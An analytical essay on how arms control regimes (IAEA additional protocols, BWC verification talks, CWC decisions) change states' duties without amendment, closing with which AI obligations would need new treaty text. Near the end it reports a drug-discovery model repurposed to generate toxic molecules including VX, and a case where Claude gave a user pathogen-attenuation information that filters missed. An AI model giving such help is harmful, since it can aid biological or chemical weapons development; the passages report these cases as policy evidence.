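Each government signs its own additional protocol with the IAEA, which takes effect for that state alone. Australia signed on 23 September 1997 and had its protocol in force by 12 December, about seven months after the Board approved the model protocol. Armenia signed six days after Australia but didn't bring its protocol into force until June 2004. Algeria signed in 2018 and had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Armenia's delay held up the new inspections only in Armenia, whereas under the CWC's amendment rule a similar delay could have held them up everywhere.

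By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had additional protocols. That same month, the 1999 amendment on the Board had 68 acceptances, although it would give no member a new duty. More than twice as many states had therefore accepted additional protocols, which require far more of governments.

Part of the explanation must be that a protocol takes effect as soon as a state joins, whereas a government that accepts the 1999 amendment gets nothing until dozens of others accept it too. Joining also brings rewards. Australia, for example, sells uranium to states without nuclear weapons only if they have an additional protocol. The Agency will conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, its most favourable finding, only if the state has both a protocol and a comprehensive agreement. This "broader conclusion"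 can lead to fewer routine inspections. According to a European Union statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, 75 states had received it and the Agency was still evaluating 63 others.

The total of 144 makes the rules look more uniform than they are. It includes India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that these six states' protocols differ a lot from the model. The American protocol lets the United States refuse access on national security grounds. Many of the other members have hardly any nuclear industry to declare, so the protocol requires little of them.

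### Who has stayed out

Forty-seven states with safeguards agreements had no additional protocol in force in mid-2025. They included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, as well as Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Their reasons vary. Brazil and Argentina already inspect each other through a joint agency, and Brazil has long resisted new duties while the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons. Egypt objects to more inspection while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

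Iran has twice applied the protocol and then stopped. It signed in 2003 and let inspectors use the new powers until 2006, when the dispute over its programme moved to the UN Security Council. It applied the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal. In February 2021 it told the IAEA that it would stop again on the 23rd, according to a timeline from the American broadcaster KVIA. Iran had never ratified the protocol, so it could stop without formally withdrawing.

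States that favour stricter inspection want the protocol to be mandatory for all parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they have not persuaded the rest. A draft final document for one of the treaty's review conferences, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, described joining the protocol as "the sovereign decision of any State" and the protocol itself as a legal obligation once in force.

### Small quantities protocols

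Other protocols to safeguards agreements reduce a state's duties. States with little or no nuclear material can have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection rules. Under the original wording, such a state did not have to send the Agency a first report on its nuclear material, and the Agency could not carry out checks there. In 2005 the Board decided this was a weakness and approved a stricter text.

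The Board could stop offering the original text of the small quantities protocol to new applicants, but it could not rewrite agreements already in force, so the IAEA has had to exchange letters with each government to change them. According to the IAEA, 86 states had the revised text on 30 June 2025 and 13 still had the original. Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had switched over the preceding twelve months. Saudi Arabia, which plans a nuclear power industry, gave up its protocol altogether.

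Twenty years is a long time for a change that requires so little of most of the states concerned. The Agency's main means of pressure is to withhold its yearly finding that a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The IAEA reported that in 2024 it reached findings for 175 of the 190 states under safeguards, and that the other 15 were those that still had the old text. Going without a finding is embarrassing for a government, but it doesn't change the government's obligations.

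### The BWC protocol talks

The BWC parties started by asking a group of government experts, known as VEREX, at their 1991 Review Conference to study whether verification was technically feasible. The experts met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to laboratory inspections. They found that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could make cheating harder.

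A majority of the parties then asked for a special conference on the report. (Iran's later amendment proposal needed the same majority for a conference, and no conference was held.) The conference met in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft a legally binding instrument. Negotiations began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete text of about 200 pages with his own compromises on the disputed points.

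His draft would have given the BWC much of what the CWC has:

- **Declarations.** Governments would have had to report their biological defence programmes and certain other sites, such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants.
- **Visits.** Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random, and others when a declaration was unclear.
- **Investigations.** A party could have requested an inquiry into a suspected breach, including a suspicious outbreak of disease.
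- **An organisation.** A new body, similar to the OPCW, would have employed the inspectors and received the declarations.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no rewording would fix it. It argued that biology is too different from nuclear or chemical technology for this kind of inspection. A small team could make a weapon with ordinary equipment in an undeclared building, or clean a declared one before inspectors arrived. Inspectors would therefore be unlikely to catch a cheat, while honest countries would expose their biological defences and their companies' trade secrets. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on dangerous materials.

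Supporters replied that visits were meant to make a secret programme harder to hide and to give other governments a lawful way to ask questions, not to prove a country innocent. They also pointed out that the draft let the host limit what visitors saw, and that the chemical industry was already subject to OPCW inspections. Critics of the American position added that the United States had pushed for weaker provisions, including on declaring biological defence sites, and then complained that the result was weak. In September the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biological defence projects, and some of those critics thought this helped explain its reluctance to accept visitors.

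The American argument about detection was stronger than its critics often admitted. Uranium enrichment needs special equipment and leaves particles that inspectors can find and date. A culture of bacteria can be destroyed within hours, and many laboratories have legitimate reasons to own the equipment used to grow it. The argument about trade secrets was weaker, because the Additional Protocol had raised the same concern and addressed it by letting hosts shield sensitive details.

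Legally, the other parties could have finished the protocol without the United States. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did something like this in 1997, when they left a forum that worked by consensus and wrote their own treaty, but the BWC states did not try. A protocol that excluded the largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less, and companies in other countries would probably have objected to visits that their American competitors escaped. The states that wanted to continue also still disagreed among themselves, above all over export controls. At the Review Conference that December, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, which has not met since, and the parties suspended the conference for a year.

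### The Working Group since 2022

For two decades after that, the parties met yearly but did not negotiate on verification. The 2022 Review Conference set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention, with seven topics, from scientific developments to compliance and verification. Its mandate, read out in a United Nations (2026) recording of the February session, is to develop measures "including possible legally-binding measures". Because the mandate says "possible", states that disagreed about a treaty stayed in the same group.

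The Working Group had 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. Its first serious attempt at a deal came in December 2024, with a plan for a Special Conference that could adopt a package without waiting for the next Review Conference. According to Longterm Wiki, a single state party undid the year's progress on the last evening. A year later the group again ended its session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the chair scheduled an extra session for February 2026.

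The draft report would recommend two new standing bodies, one to review science and technology and one to help countries with the peaceful uses of biology. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, marks the text that delegations have accepted, whether in a formal meeting or only informally. According to CBW Events, the marked text made up about 60 per cent of the draft when the February session opened and 75 per cent when it closed. It made up 93.5 per cent at the end of the August session.

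That figure makes a deal look closer than it was. Even the green text is provisional, and if the group doesn't adopt the whole report, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted. The August session began badly because delegations refused to formally confirm some paragraphs they had accepted in private. Meyer sent everyone home early and told them to think about whether they wanted to be serious. The text still without agreement was also the hardest. Meyer had set aside the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting so that other work could continue, and he later set aside trade sanctions too.

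Transfers of materials and technology remained among the most contested issues, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's review of the session, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some states want easier access to biological technology, while exporters insist on the right to refuse sales that might help somebody build a weapon. The same disagreement divided the Ad Hoc Group in the 1990s.

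The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on the 11th. In a video address reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that the 2027 Review Conference could act on it. He warned that AI and other advances were making the destructive power of biology more accessible.

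### Must verification be legally binding?

The Working Group's draft would have the 2027 Review Conference create another group, open to all parties, to discuss compliance and verification. The Working Group has not been negotiating a verification system itself. Delegations broadly agree on setting up the new group but have argued at length about what it may discuss.

The February draft repeated the 2022 phrase about "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations objected to "possible", as they had in 2022, arguing that a verification system without legal force can't be effective. Others replied that voluntary measures could accompany a binding core, and that the new group should be free to consider both. A Dutch diplomat consulted the delegations and concluded that the chair's original wording was still the best basis. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding",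 according to CBW Events.

The states that insist on binding rules have the better legal argument, because a party that has only volunteered to receive inspectors can turn them away. But insisting on binding rules from the start makes it easy for a reluctant government to prevent any progress by supporting verification in principle and never accepting a particular treaty. Voluntary visits would at least give inspectors practice, and might show whether the American objections of 2001 were right.

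Delegations also disagreed about which duties to verify. The United States wanted the new group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted wider coverage, and some wanted to include Article X, under which parties promise to share technology for peaceful purposes. By the end of August, delegations had provisionally agreed on nearly all of this passage, through a compromise based on the wording of Article I.

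Even if the report survives, there will be no obligation until the Review Conference adopts the recommendations, the new group agrees on measures, the parties turn those measures into a treaty text, and governments ratify it. Meyer told delegates in August that the group might need to find ways for the 2027 Review Conference to put parts of its report into effect immediately, because otherwise those parts could wait until the following conference, which is not expected until 2032.

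If the report fails, it isn't clear what would replace it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" and that the parties would be back where they were in 2021. Some delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better. Richard Guthrie suggests in CBW Events that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice for work on investigating alleged use. It has no clause on sharing technology, so delegates there would not have to balance investigations against technology sharing.

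### How consensus became a veto

The BWC's text does not require consensus. The rules of procedure for its Review Conferences are usually understood to allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort, but in practice the parties don't hold such votes.

The veto comes from the parties' practice of deciding by consensus at every stage. A Review Conference decides what a working group may discuss, the group decides what to recommend, and the next Review Conference decides whether to adopt it. A government can stop a proposal on its own at any of these stages. It can also agree at the first stage, to avoid a public argument, and object at the last.

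Most delegations in the Working Group broadly support the draft. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that have objected in recent sessions, and reports that their ministers agreed, a week before the August meeting, to cooperate more closely on the convention. The United States has also held up agreement. In August it was the only delegation to refuse to join a consensus on how to describe the regional balance of scientific experts, and the only one to speak against letting donors other than BWC parties contribute to a fund.

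Delegates are arguing over whether the veto should extend to the new bodies. Some want scientific reports to need consensus, although many of them would accept a report that set out the experts' differing views. The draft also had the Review Conference choose the science body's broad themes "by consensus", but several delegations wanted to delete those words. Delegates also disagree about what should happen if a Review Conference can't agree on one of its tasks. The annual meeting could take over the task, as it did in 2017, or the new bodies could stall for five years.

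Consensus has advantages in arms control. A state outvoted on a question of national security may not comply, and the 2022 mandate exists because every party could accept it. Several delegations told the February session that cooperation between states depends on consensus. But consensus works only if governments give way on secondary points, and according to the CBW Events report on that session, a few delegations held up progress, partly because of inertia in their old positions.

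### What a protocol gains and loses

A protocol lets willing states accept new obligations without waiting for everyone else to ratify, but only once its text has been agreed. The IAEA's 35-member Board could approve a model protocol and offer it to each government, and the agency's inspectors were ready to apply it. Because no state could be bound against its will, governments had less reason to fight over every line. The BWC had no board or inspectors, and its parties tried to agree on the duties and a new organisation at the same time, in a group where any of them could block agreement. The negotiations failed before the parties had agreed on a text, so willing states had no protocol to join.

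The drawback of a separate protocol is that a state can stay out of it. If the Additional Protocol had been an amendment to the IAEA Statute that imposed the same duties directly, and the same states had accepted it, it would by now have passed the two-thirds threshold and bound every member, including states that have stayed out, such as Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. But the states willing to accept those duties would probably have waited more than a decade for the amendment to take effect, and some might have refused a text that would bind other states without their consent.

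Pressure can make up part of the difference. Suppliers can refuse to trade with states that stay out, and the IAEA can publish the list of who has joined. Pressure works best on governments that want nuclear technology from abroad and have nothing to hide. It is much less likely to move a government with a secret weapons programme, the problem that led to the Additional Protocol. Iraq brought one into force only in 2012, nine years after the fall of Saddam Hussein.

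## What can states change by decision or agreed interpretation alone?

A decision of the parties needs no ratification, so it can take effect on the day delegates adopt it. The parties to the CWC have used decisions to manage missed destruction deadlines, begin identifying the users of chemical weapons, and restrict what police forces may do with toxic chemicals. They had to vote each time. In the two more recent cases, opponents said the majority had in effect amended the convention without following Article XV.

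### Where the authority comes from

Article VIII of the CWC lets the Conference of the States Parties make decisions on any question a party raises about the convention, and requires it to act to promote the convention's purpose. If consensus fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. The BWC's Review Conferences have no comparable power, because Article XII provides only for the parties to meet and review how the convention is working.

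Winning a vote doesn't prove that a body stayed within its powers. The International Court of Justice made this point in a 1996 opinion on the World Health Organization, which *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (Orakhelashvili, 2020) cites against the OPCW. The OPCW had already lost a case over its Conference's removal of the Director-General, José Bustani, in April 2002. The Conference had relied on its general power because the convention did not specifically authorise a dismissal. An international labour tribunal set the removal aside in 2003 because Bustani had not had a fair chance to defend himself. But *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2014) recounts that the tribunal accepted that the Conference had "a broad competence" over problems within the scope of the convention.

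The parties can settle an interpretation by agreement, so no body needs a special power to do it. Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of any agreement on interpretation that the parties reach after the treaty is concluded. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, says that such a "subsequent agreement" need not be legally binding. The parties must, however, share a common understanding, which means that they know of the interpretation and accept it. A party's silence can sometimes count as acceptance, but a vote against the interpretation hardly can. In 2014 the International Court of Justice refused to treat certain resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as subsequent agreements because some members, notably Japan, had not supported them.

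An agreed interpretation can clarify a duty, but it can't create one that the text doesn't support. Suppose a treaty requires states to report every factory that makes chlorine. The parties could agree to read "factory" as including a waterworks that makes its own chlorine, but they could not read the requirement as obliging shops that sell bleach to admit inspectors, because the treaty has no provisions on shops or inspections.

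The BWC parties have generally interpreted the convention without changing it. They agreed that it bans the use of biological weapons, and in 1996 they declared that experiments releasing harmful pathogens into the open air without a peaceful or protective justification are inconsistent with Article I. The article already banned having such pathogens without that justification, so the declaration only applied an existing rule to a particular practice.

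### The missed destruction deadline

The CWC gave states ten years from its entry into force to destroy their chemical weapons and let the Conference extend the period by up to five more, so the last possible date was 29 April 2012. By the end of 2011, Libya had destroyed 54 per cent of its Category 1 weapons (those based on Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard), Russia 60 per cent and the United States 90 per cent, according to the OPCW's annual report. A broken heating unit, sanctions and a civil war had interrupted Libya's work. In its 2006 request for an extension to 2012, the United States had warned that it did not expect to finish by then.

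Moving the date would have required a full amendment, because the ten-year limit is in Article IV itself, which the simplified procedure for technical changes to the annexes cannot alter. Article XII allows the Conference to suspend a party's rights for failing to fix a compliance problem, but the Executive Council did not think this was workable either. The parties also did not want to reinterpret the deadline. Their 2010 session had warned against anything that would lead to "the rewriting of or reinterpreting of Convention's provisions".

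On 1 December 2011 the Conference set conditions for finishing destruction late, which it published in the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). The three states would complete destruction "in the shortest time possible", at their own expense and under the usual inspection. Each had to submit a detailed plan with a completion date, report to every regular session of the Council, and invite a Council delegation to see the work. The Director-General would report separately, using the inspectors' findings. The text states that further extensions "are not possible", so a state that missed the date remained in breach.

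The vote was 101 to 1, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. Iran cast the only vote against the decision because it thought it too lenient. It wanted the Conference to say openly that the three states were not complying, report them to the United Nations and set a short time limit.

The Conference based the decision on its general powers to promote the convention's purpose, oversee its implementation and ensure compliance. Asada, who took part in the last stage of the CWC negotiations, doesn't recall anyone discussing a procedure for cases like this. He compares the result to the non-compliance procedures of environmental treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which try to bring a state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. The 2011 text likewise attributes the delay to reasons unrelated to the three states' commitment.

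The Conference used its powers carefully here. It did not change the deadline, and the only states it gave extra work had accepted the decision. Iran's concern about timing was reasonable, since Russia planned to finish in December 2015 but took until September 2017. Libya also finished about a year late. The United States finished in July 2023, two months ahead of its plan. Suspending these states' rights would probably not have sped up the destruction of their weapons.

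### Naming the users of chemical weapons

In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed a renewal of the team's mandate in October 2017. On 30 May 2018 eleven governments asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference, and the United Kingdom submitted a draft decision that would give the work to the OPCW alone.

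The session opened on 26 June. Opponents of the draft proposed five changes to it, none of which won more than 23 votes, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). On 27 June the Conference adopted the decision by 82 votes to 24. SIPRI counts 26 abstentions.

The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, requires the Technical Secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Elsewhere, the Director-General may provide experts to help identify the attackers, but only if the state investigating an attack on its territory asks for them. As its legal basis, the decision cites the Conference's general powers and the Secretariat's duty to carry out verification. It also cites a paragraph of the Verification Annex that requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report anything they find that might help identify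 the origin of the weapons.

Russia replied that no OPCW body had a mandate to assign responsibility, and that only an amendment under Article XV could provide one. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), the decision also intruded on the Security Council and created commitments that states had not accepted when they joined. Russia pointed out that 111 of the 193 parties had not voted for it. Ecuador thought any decision that might imply an amendment should require consensus. India, which also voted no, cited "incomplete consultations", according to Scroll.in's *India condemns use of chemical weapons but votes against decision*.

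Orakhelashvili concludes that the decision was unlawful, but for a narrower reason than Russia's. He accepts that attribution may fall within the OPCW's broad purpose, and that the Conference might lawfully have set up an investigating body under its own control. But he thinks it could not hand the task to the Secretariat, whose role is to assist the other bodies. He argues that verification concerns whether states possess weapons, not who used them, and that the Secretariat should refer doubts about compliance to the Council, not resolve them itself. He also doubts that investigators could do the job without the Security Council's power to make Syria cooperate.

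The treaty's text answers most of this well. Article VIII, which Orakhelashvili quotes, lets the Secretariat carry out functions "delegated to it by the Conference". The Verification Annex has a part on investigating alleged use, so verification was never only about possession. Russia's complaint about new commitments is also weak, because the decision obliges no state to admit the investigators or answer their questions. The main direct cost to members is financial, and Russia objected that the OPCW's budget had grown by €4 million to pay for attribution. However, naming the culprit goes further than noting where a weapon came from, and a government could doubt in good faith that the drafters meant the Secretariat to do it.

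The Secretariat created an Investigation and Identification Team, which the Syrian government of the time refused to work with. In April 2020 the team found the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, according to HSToday. A year later the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*. The decision to assign blame therefore led to a formal penalty, but Article XII expressly grants the power to impose that penalty.

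Russia still maintains that attribution goes beyond the convention's mandate. Its representative told the Executive Council so in October 2025, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

### Sedating chemicals and the police

Some chemicals, such as the surgical opioid fentanyl, act on the central nervous system and can make people unconscious. When Russia used such chemicals to end the siege of a Moscow theatre in 2002, 129 hostages died, according to the US State Department, quoted in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The CWC permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement if their types and quantities fit that purpose, but it does not specify whether a sedating mist can ever qualify.

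On 1 December 2021, in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, the Conference "understood" the aerosolised use of these chemicals to be "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It drew on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that the margin between a sedating dose and a lethal one can be very small when the chemical is in the air, because it spreads unevenly and people react differently. The advisers also distinguished these chemicals from riot control agents such as tear gas, which irritate the senses for a short time.

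The decision covers only aerosols used in law enforcement, so it does not affect anaesthetics in hospitals. States also asked the scientific advisers to keep the subject under review, because the understanding depends on the current state of the science. Fifty-two states co-sponsored the decision, which passed by 85 votes to 10.

China, Iran, Russia and Syria responded that the decision altered the parties' obligations and so "amounts to an amendment". They argued in the OPCW's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) that the convention lets each state choose its own methods of law enforcement, and that a body created by the treaty can't take this right away. They concluded that the decision could have no legal effect on any party. TASS reported that Russia's envoy also complained that the decision did not name the chemicals it covered, which he said numbered about 10,000. Palestine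 supported efforts to ban this use but abstained over the integrity of the procedure, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of the State of Palestine* (2021).

The OPCW (2021) said the decision made the Conference's understanding of the convention clearer. The State Department went further and said the vote had effectively ended the law enforcement exemption for these aerosols.

The decision is a reasonable reading of the treaty. The requirement that types and quantities fit the purpose must rule out some chemicals, and a gas that kills many of the people it is meant to rescue is a good candidate. The decision closely resembles the BWC parties' statement on open-air experiments in form, but the BWC parties adopted theirs by consensus, while ten CWC parties voted against this one. That makes it hard to call the decision a subsequent agreement between the parties, though it is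 good evidence of how the majority reads the treaty. The OPCW's more modest description of the decision seems more legally accurate than the State Department's.

### The BWC's yearly declarations

The BWC's confidence-building measures began at the Second Review Conference in 1986. States were to exchange information on laboratories and outbreaks, and to encourage scientists to publish their work and meet one another. A meeting of experts worked out the details in 1987. The Third Review Conference added subjects in 1991, including biological defence programmes, past weapons programmes, vaccine plants and national laws.

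The legal basis was Article V, in which the parties promise to consult and cooperate in solving problems. That is a weak basis for a yearly report on vaccine plants, and governments usually describe the measures as politically rather than legally binding. The parties agreed to them by consensus and had little reason to dispute the Review Conference's powers, because a government that disliked the forms could choose not to submit them.

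Many governments have failed to file returns. The United Nations' text of the 1996 Final Declaration records that participation had "not been universal" and that some returns were late or incomplete, partly because of technical difficulties. The 48 states that filed by the 2017 deadline were about 27 per cent of the parties at the time, and others filed late. In recent years roughly half of the parties have filed a return, although the parties agreed to do so almost forty years ago.

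The 1996 conference noted that the Ad Hoc Group negotiating the BWC protocol was considering whether to build the measures into the new regime. The parties therefore seem to have understood that a legally binding duty to report would need a new instrument. Reporting stayed voluntary when the protocol talks collapsed.

### The IAEA's rule on early design information

A standard safeguards agreement requires a state to give the IAEA design information about a new nuclear plant as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. It leaves the time limit to "subsidiary arrangements", a technical document that the state and the Agency agree on separately. The usual limit was once 180 days before the plant received nuclear material, so a state could spend years building an enrichment plant without reporting it. In February 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board of Governors called on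 states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it.

The Board's decision did not by itself change any state's arrangements, so the Agency had to persuade each government to accept the new rule. Iran accepted it only in February 2003, six months after an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The old rule had not yet required Iran to declare the plant.

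In March 2007, after the Security Council had tightened sanctions, Iran announced a return to the 180-day rule, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The Agency answered that the safeguards agreement lets the two sides change the arrangements by mutual agreement but gives neither a right to suspend them unilaterally.

The Agency had the better argument, because the agreement requires no ratification for such a change and Iran had accepted the change in writing. Still, the Agency's legal adviser told the Board in 2009 that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements but would be difficult to call a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The agreement's wording was broad, and the Agency had for many years accepted the 180-day limit as satisfying it.

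The dispute mattered in September 2009, when Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, under construction inside a mountain near Qom. Iran said it had decided on the project after March 2007, so on its view of the law it had reported the plant earlier than required. The Agency had information that design work began in 2006, when Iran still accepted the new rule. That November the Board voted 25 to 3, with six abstentions, for a resolution urging Iran to apply the rule. In June 2010 the Security Council, whose orders bind every member of the United Nations, required Iran to do so. Iran applied the rule again only under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021.

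### How far a majority can go

States can adopt decisions quickly. The Conference adopted the attribution decision 28 days after governments asked for the session. The Executive Council sent its recommendation on sedating chemicals to the Conference in March 2021, and the Conference acted on it that December. None of the three CWC decisions could have passed as an amendment. An amendment would have needed 97 votes in favor and none against, and the sponsors had 82 votes in 2018 and 85 in 2021. In 2011, 101 states supported the text, but Iran alone could have defeated it as an amendment.

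This route is fast, but opponents can go on contesting the result. The CWC allows the Conference to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it, but the court has never ruled on the 2018 or 2021 decision. Both sides may prefer it that way, since an adverse opinion would undermine the attribution work and a favourable one would deprive Russia of its main legal argument.

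Voting can also damage cooperation on other business. At the Conference's November 2019 session, Russia and China objected forcefully to the draft budget. According to CBW Events, the United States suggested that the two countries really wanted to stop the attribution work, and called for a roll-call vote. In 2021 the four objecting states called for a return to consensus.

A decision is most likely to work despite a state's objection when others can carry it out without that state. The OPCW's investigators could publish findings on Syria without Russia's consent and without visiting the attack sites. The 2021 decision on sedating aerosols depends much more on the governments that rejected it. One of them could continue developing these aerosols and describe the work as law enforcement, and the decision gives inspectors no new right to check.

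## Which AI obligations would need an amendment at all?

Of the AI duties proposed for these treaties, only a duty to declare AI models or computing centres and open them to inspectors clearly needs new binding text. Both weapons conventions already forbid governments to use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. They arguably also require governments to make AI developers guard against such misuse. General rules on AI safety would fit better in a new treaty.

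No government appears to have formally proposed an AI amendment to any of the three treaties.

| AI duty | BWC | CWC | IAEA Statute | What states would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not using AI to make a banned weapon | Article I | Article I | Not covered | Nothing new |
| Not helping others to do so | Article III | Article I | Not covered | Nothing new |
| Making developers guard their models against such misuse | Arguably Article IV | Arguably Articles VI and VII | Not covered | National laws, perhaps with an agreed interpretation |
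| Reporting voluntarily on AI models | Possible under Article V | Possible under the Conference's general powers | Nuclear uses of AI only | A decision |
| Declaring models or computing centres and admitting inspectors | Not covered | Not covered, apart from challenge inspections | Not covered | An amendment or protocol; for the IAEA, an amendment and then inspection agreements |
| General AI safety | Outside its purpose | Outside its purpose | Outside its purpose | A new treaty |

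### Using AI to make a banned weapon

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins held for hostile purposes, "whatever their origin or method of production". The CWC's definition of a toxic chemical is just as broad. A government therefore breaks the same rule whether or not its scientists use AI to design a weapon.

Under the general purpose criterion, whether it is lawful to design a virus with AI depends on what the virus is for. The viruses that American researchers designed with AI in August 2026 were meant only to combat bacteria such as E. coli, according to *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026). A military laboratory that used the same software to make a human virus deadlier, for use in war, would violate Article I.

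The two conventions differ slightly on whom a party may not help. CWC parties promise not to assist "anyone" in doing what the convention bans. Article III of the BWC forbids a party to transfer biological weapons to any recipient, but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. If a government gave a terrorist group an AI model built to design pathogens, the ban on assistance would not cover it, and the ban on transfers might not either, because the model is neither an agent nor a toxin. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 closes most of this gap by forbidding every state to support non-state groups that try to acquire such weapons.

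A design that exists only on a computer is a harder case. Neither convention bans research as such, and a genetic sequence in a file is not yet a microbe. In work published in 2022, scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists made none of them and wanted to warn others of the danger, so they were not developing a weapon. If a defence ministry had run the same search to find a new weapon, it would be hard to argue that this was not development, which both conventions ban.

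INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, an essay from the US National Defense University, argues that weapons bans can fall short when the weapon is a workflow of data, design tools, DNA synthesis and repeated experiments, and that the BWC's 1972 definitions are strained. But the difficulty is mostly in proving intent, because a file of sequences reveals little about what its owner means to do with it. Adding the words "artificial intelligence" to Article I would not change that. If the parties wanted to remove any legal doubt, they could declare at a Review Conference that designing a weapon on a computer counts as developing it, much as they declared in 1996 that using a biological weapon violates Article I.

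Some proposals would need more than a new interpretation of the existing text. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) suggests widening the BWC's definitions to cover organisms that eat away at infrastructure and the corruption of "cyber-biological systems". The present text probably covers the organisms already, because Article I does not depend on what an agent damages. The text does not generally cover the corruption of computer systems. If hackers working for a government made a laboratory's DNA equipment produce a toxin, the toxin would fall under the ban, but an attack that only destroyed the laboratory's data would not. Banning such attacks under the BWC would take an amendment or a protocol.

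### Must governments make developers guard their models?

Article IV of the BWC requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development and acquisition of biological weapons on its territory. Article VII of the CWC requires each party to forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to do anything the convention forbids to the party itself, including helping others do what it prohibits. Article VI of the CWC also requires each party to take the measures needed to ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes.

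A government could use these duties as the basis for a law requiring AI companies to test their models for dangerous knowledge, refuse certain requests and protect the models from theft. Lawyers could dispute whether the conventions oblige a government to pass such a law.

The best argument that the BWC already requires governments to act on dangerous AI models is the word "prevent" in Article IV. A law that punishes people for making a weapon prohibits the act, but it may come too late to prevent it. The parties have also accepted that Article IV covers more than weapons, since several Review Conferences have called for national measures to keep dangerous pathogens secure in laboratories. A government would hardly be taking "any necessary measures" if it knew that a model on its territory would give real help to an attacker and did nothing.

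*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) makes a similar case about companies that make DNA to order. The paper considers it compatible with the convention for these companies to screen both sequences and customers, because screening controls access to prohibited material without hampering peaceful work. It recommends that states explicitly recognise this, develop best practices with industry and others, and harmonise their national and international controls. States could do all of this without an amendment, and could take the same steps for AI models. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the DNA of a dangerous virus is much closer to being a weapon than a chatbot's answer is.

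What states do under a treaty counts in its interpretation, and opponents can point out that states have so far not treated safeguards on models as compulsory. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes safeguards on the most advanced American models as mostly voluntary, and notes that DNA screening is not mandatory across the whole private market. No party appears to have accused the United States of breaching Article IV for that reason.

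Opponents can also cite the BWC's wording. Article IV obliges governments to prevent weapons, not the spread of knowledge, and lets each government judge which measures are necessary. Article X requires parties to avoid hampering economic and technological development when they carry out the convention. A textbook or a laboratory freezer could help a weapons programme too, but few would argue that the BWC obliges governments to license publishers.

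Even a company that takes safeguards seriously will let some dangerous work through. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons, according to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. In one case its model, Claude, gave a user information because the research could serve peaceful ends and was explicitly about attenuation (weakening a pathogen). Anthropic's filters did not block the exchange. The company tries to judge intent from signs such as the pathogen involved, the user's institution and any attempt to hide a location, but none is conclusive.

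Article IV is probably best read as requiring a serious effort, not a guarantee. A government would struggle to defend ignoring a model that it knew gave substantial help with making weapons. But it could say it was complying whether it supervised companies' own tests or required a licence for every model.

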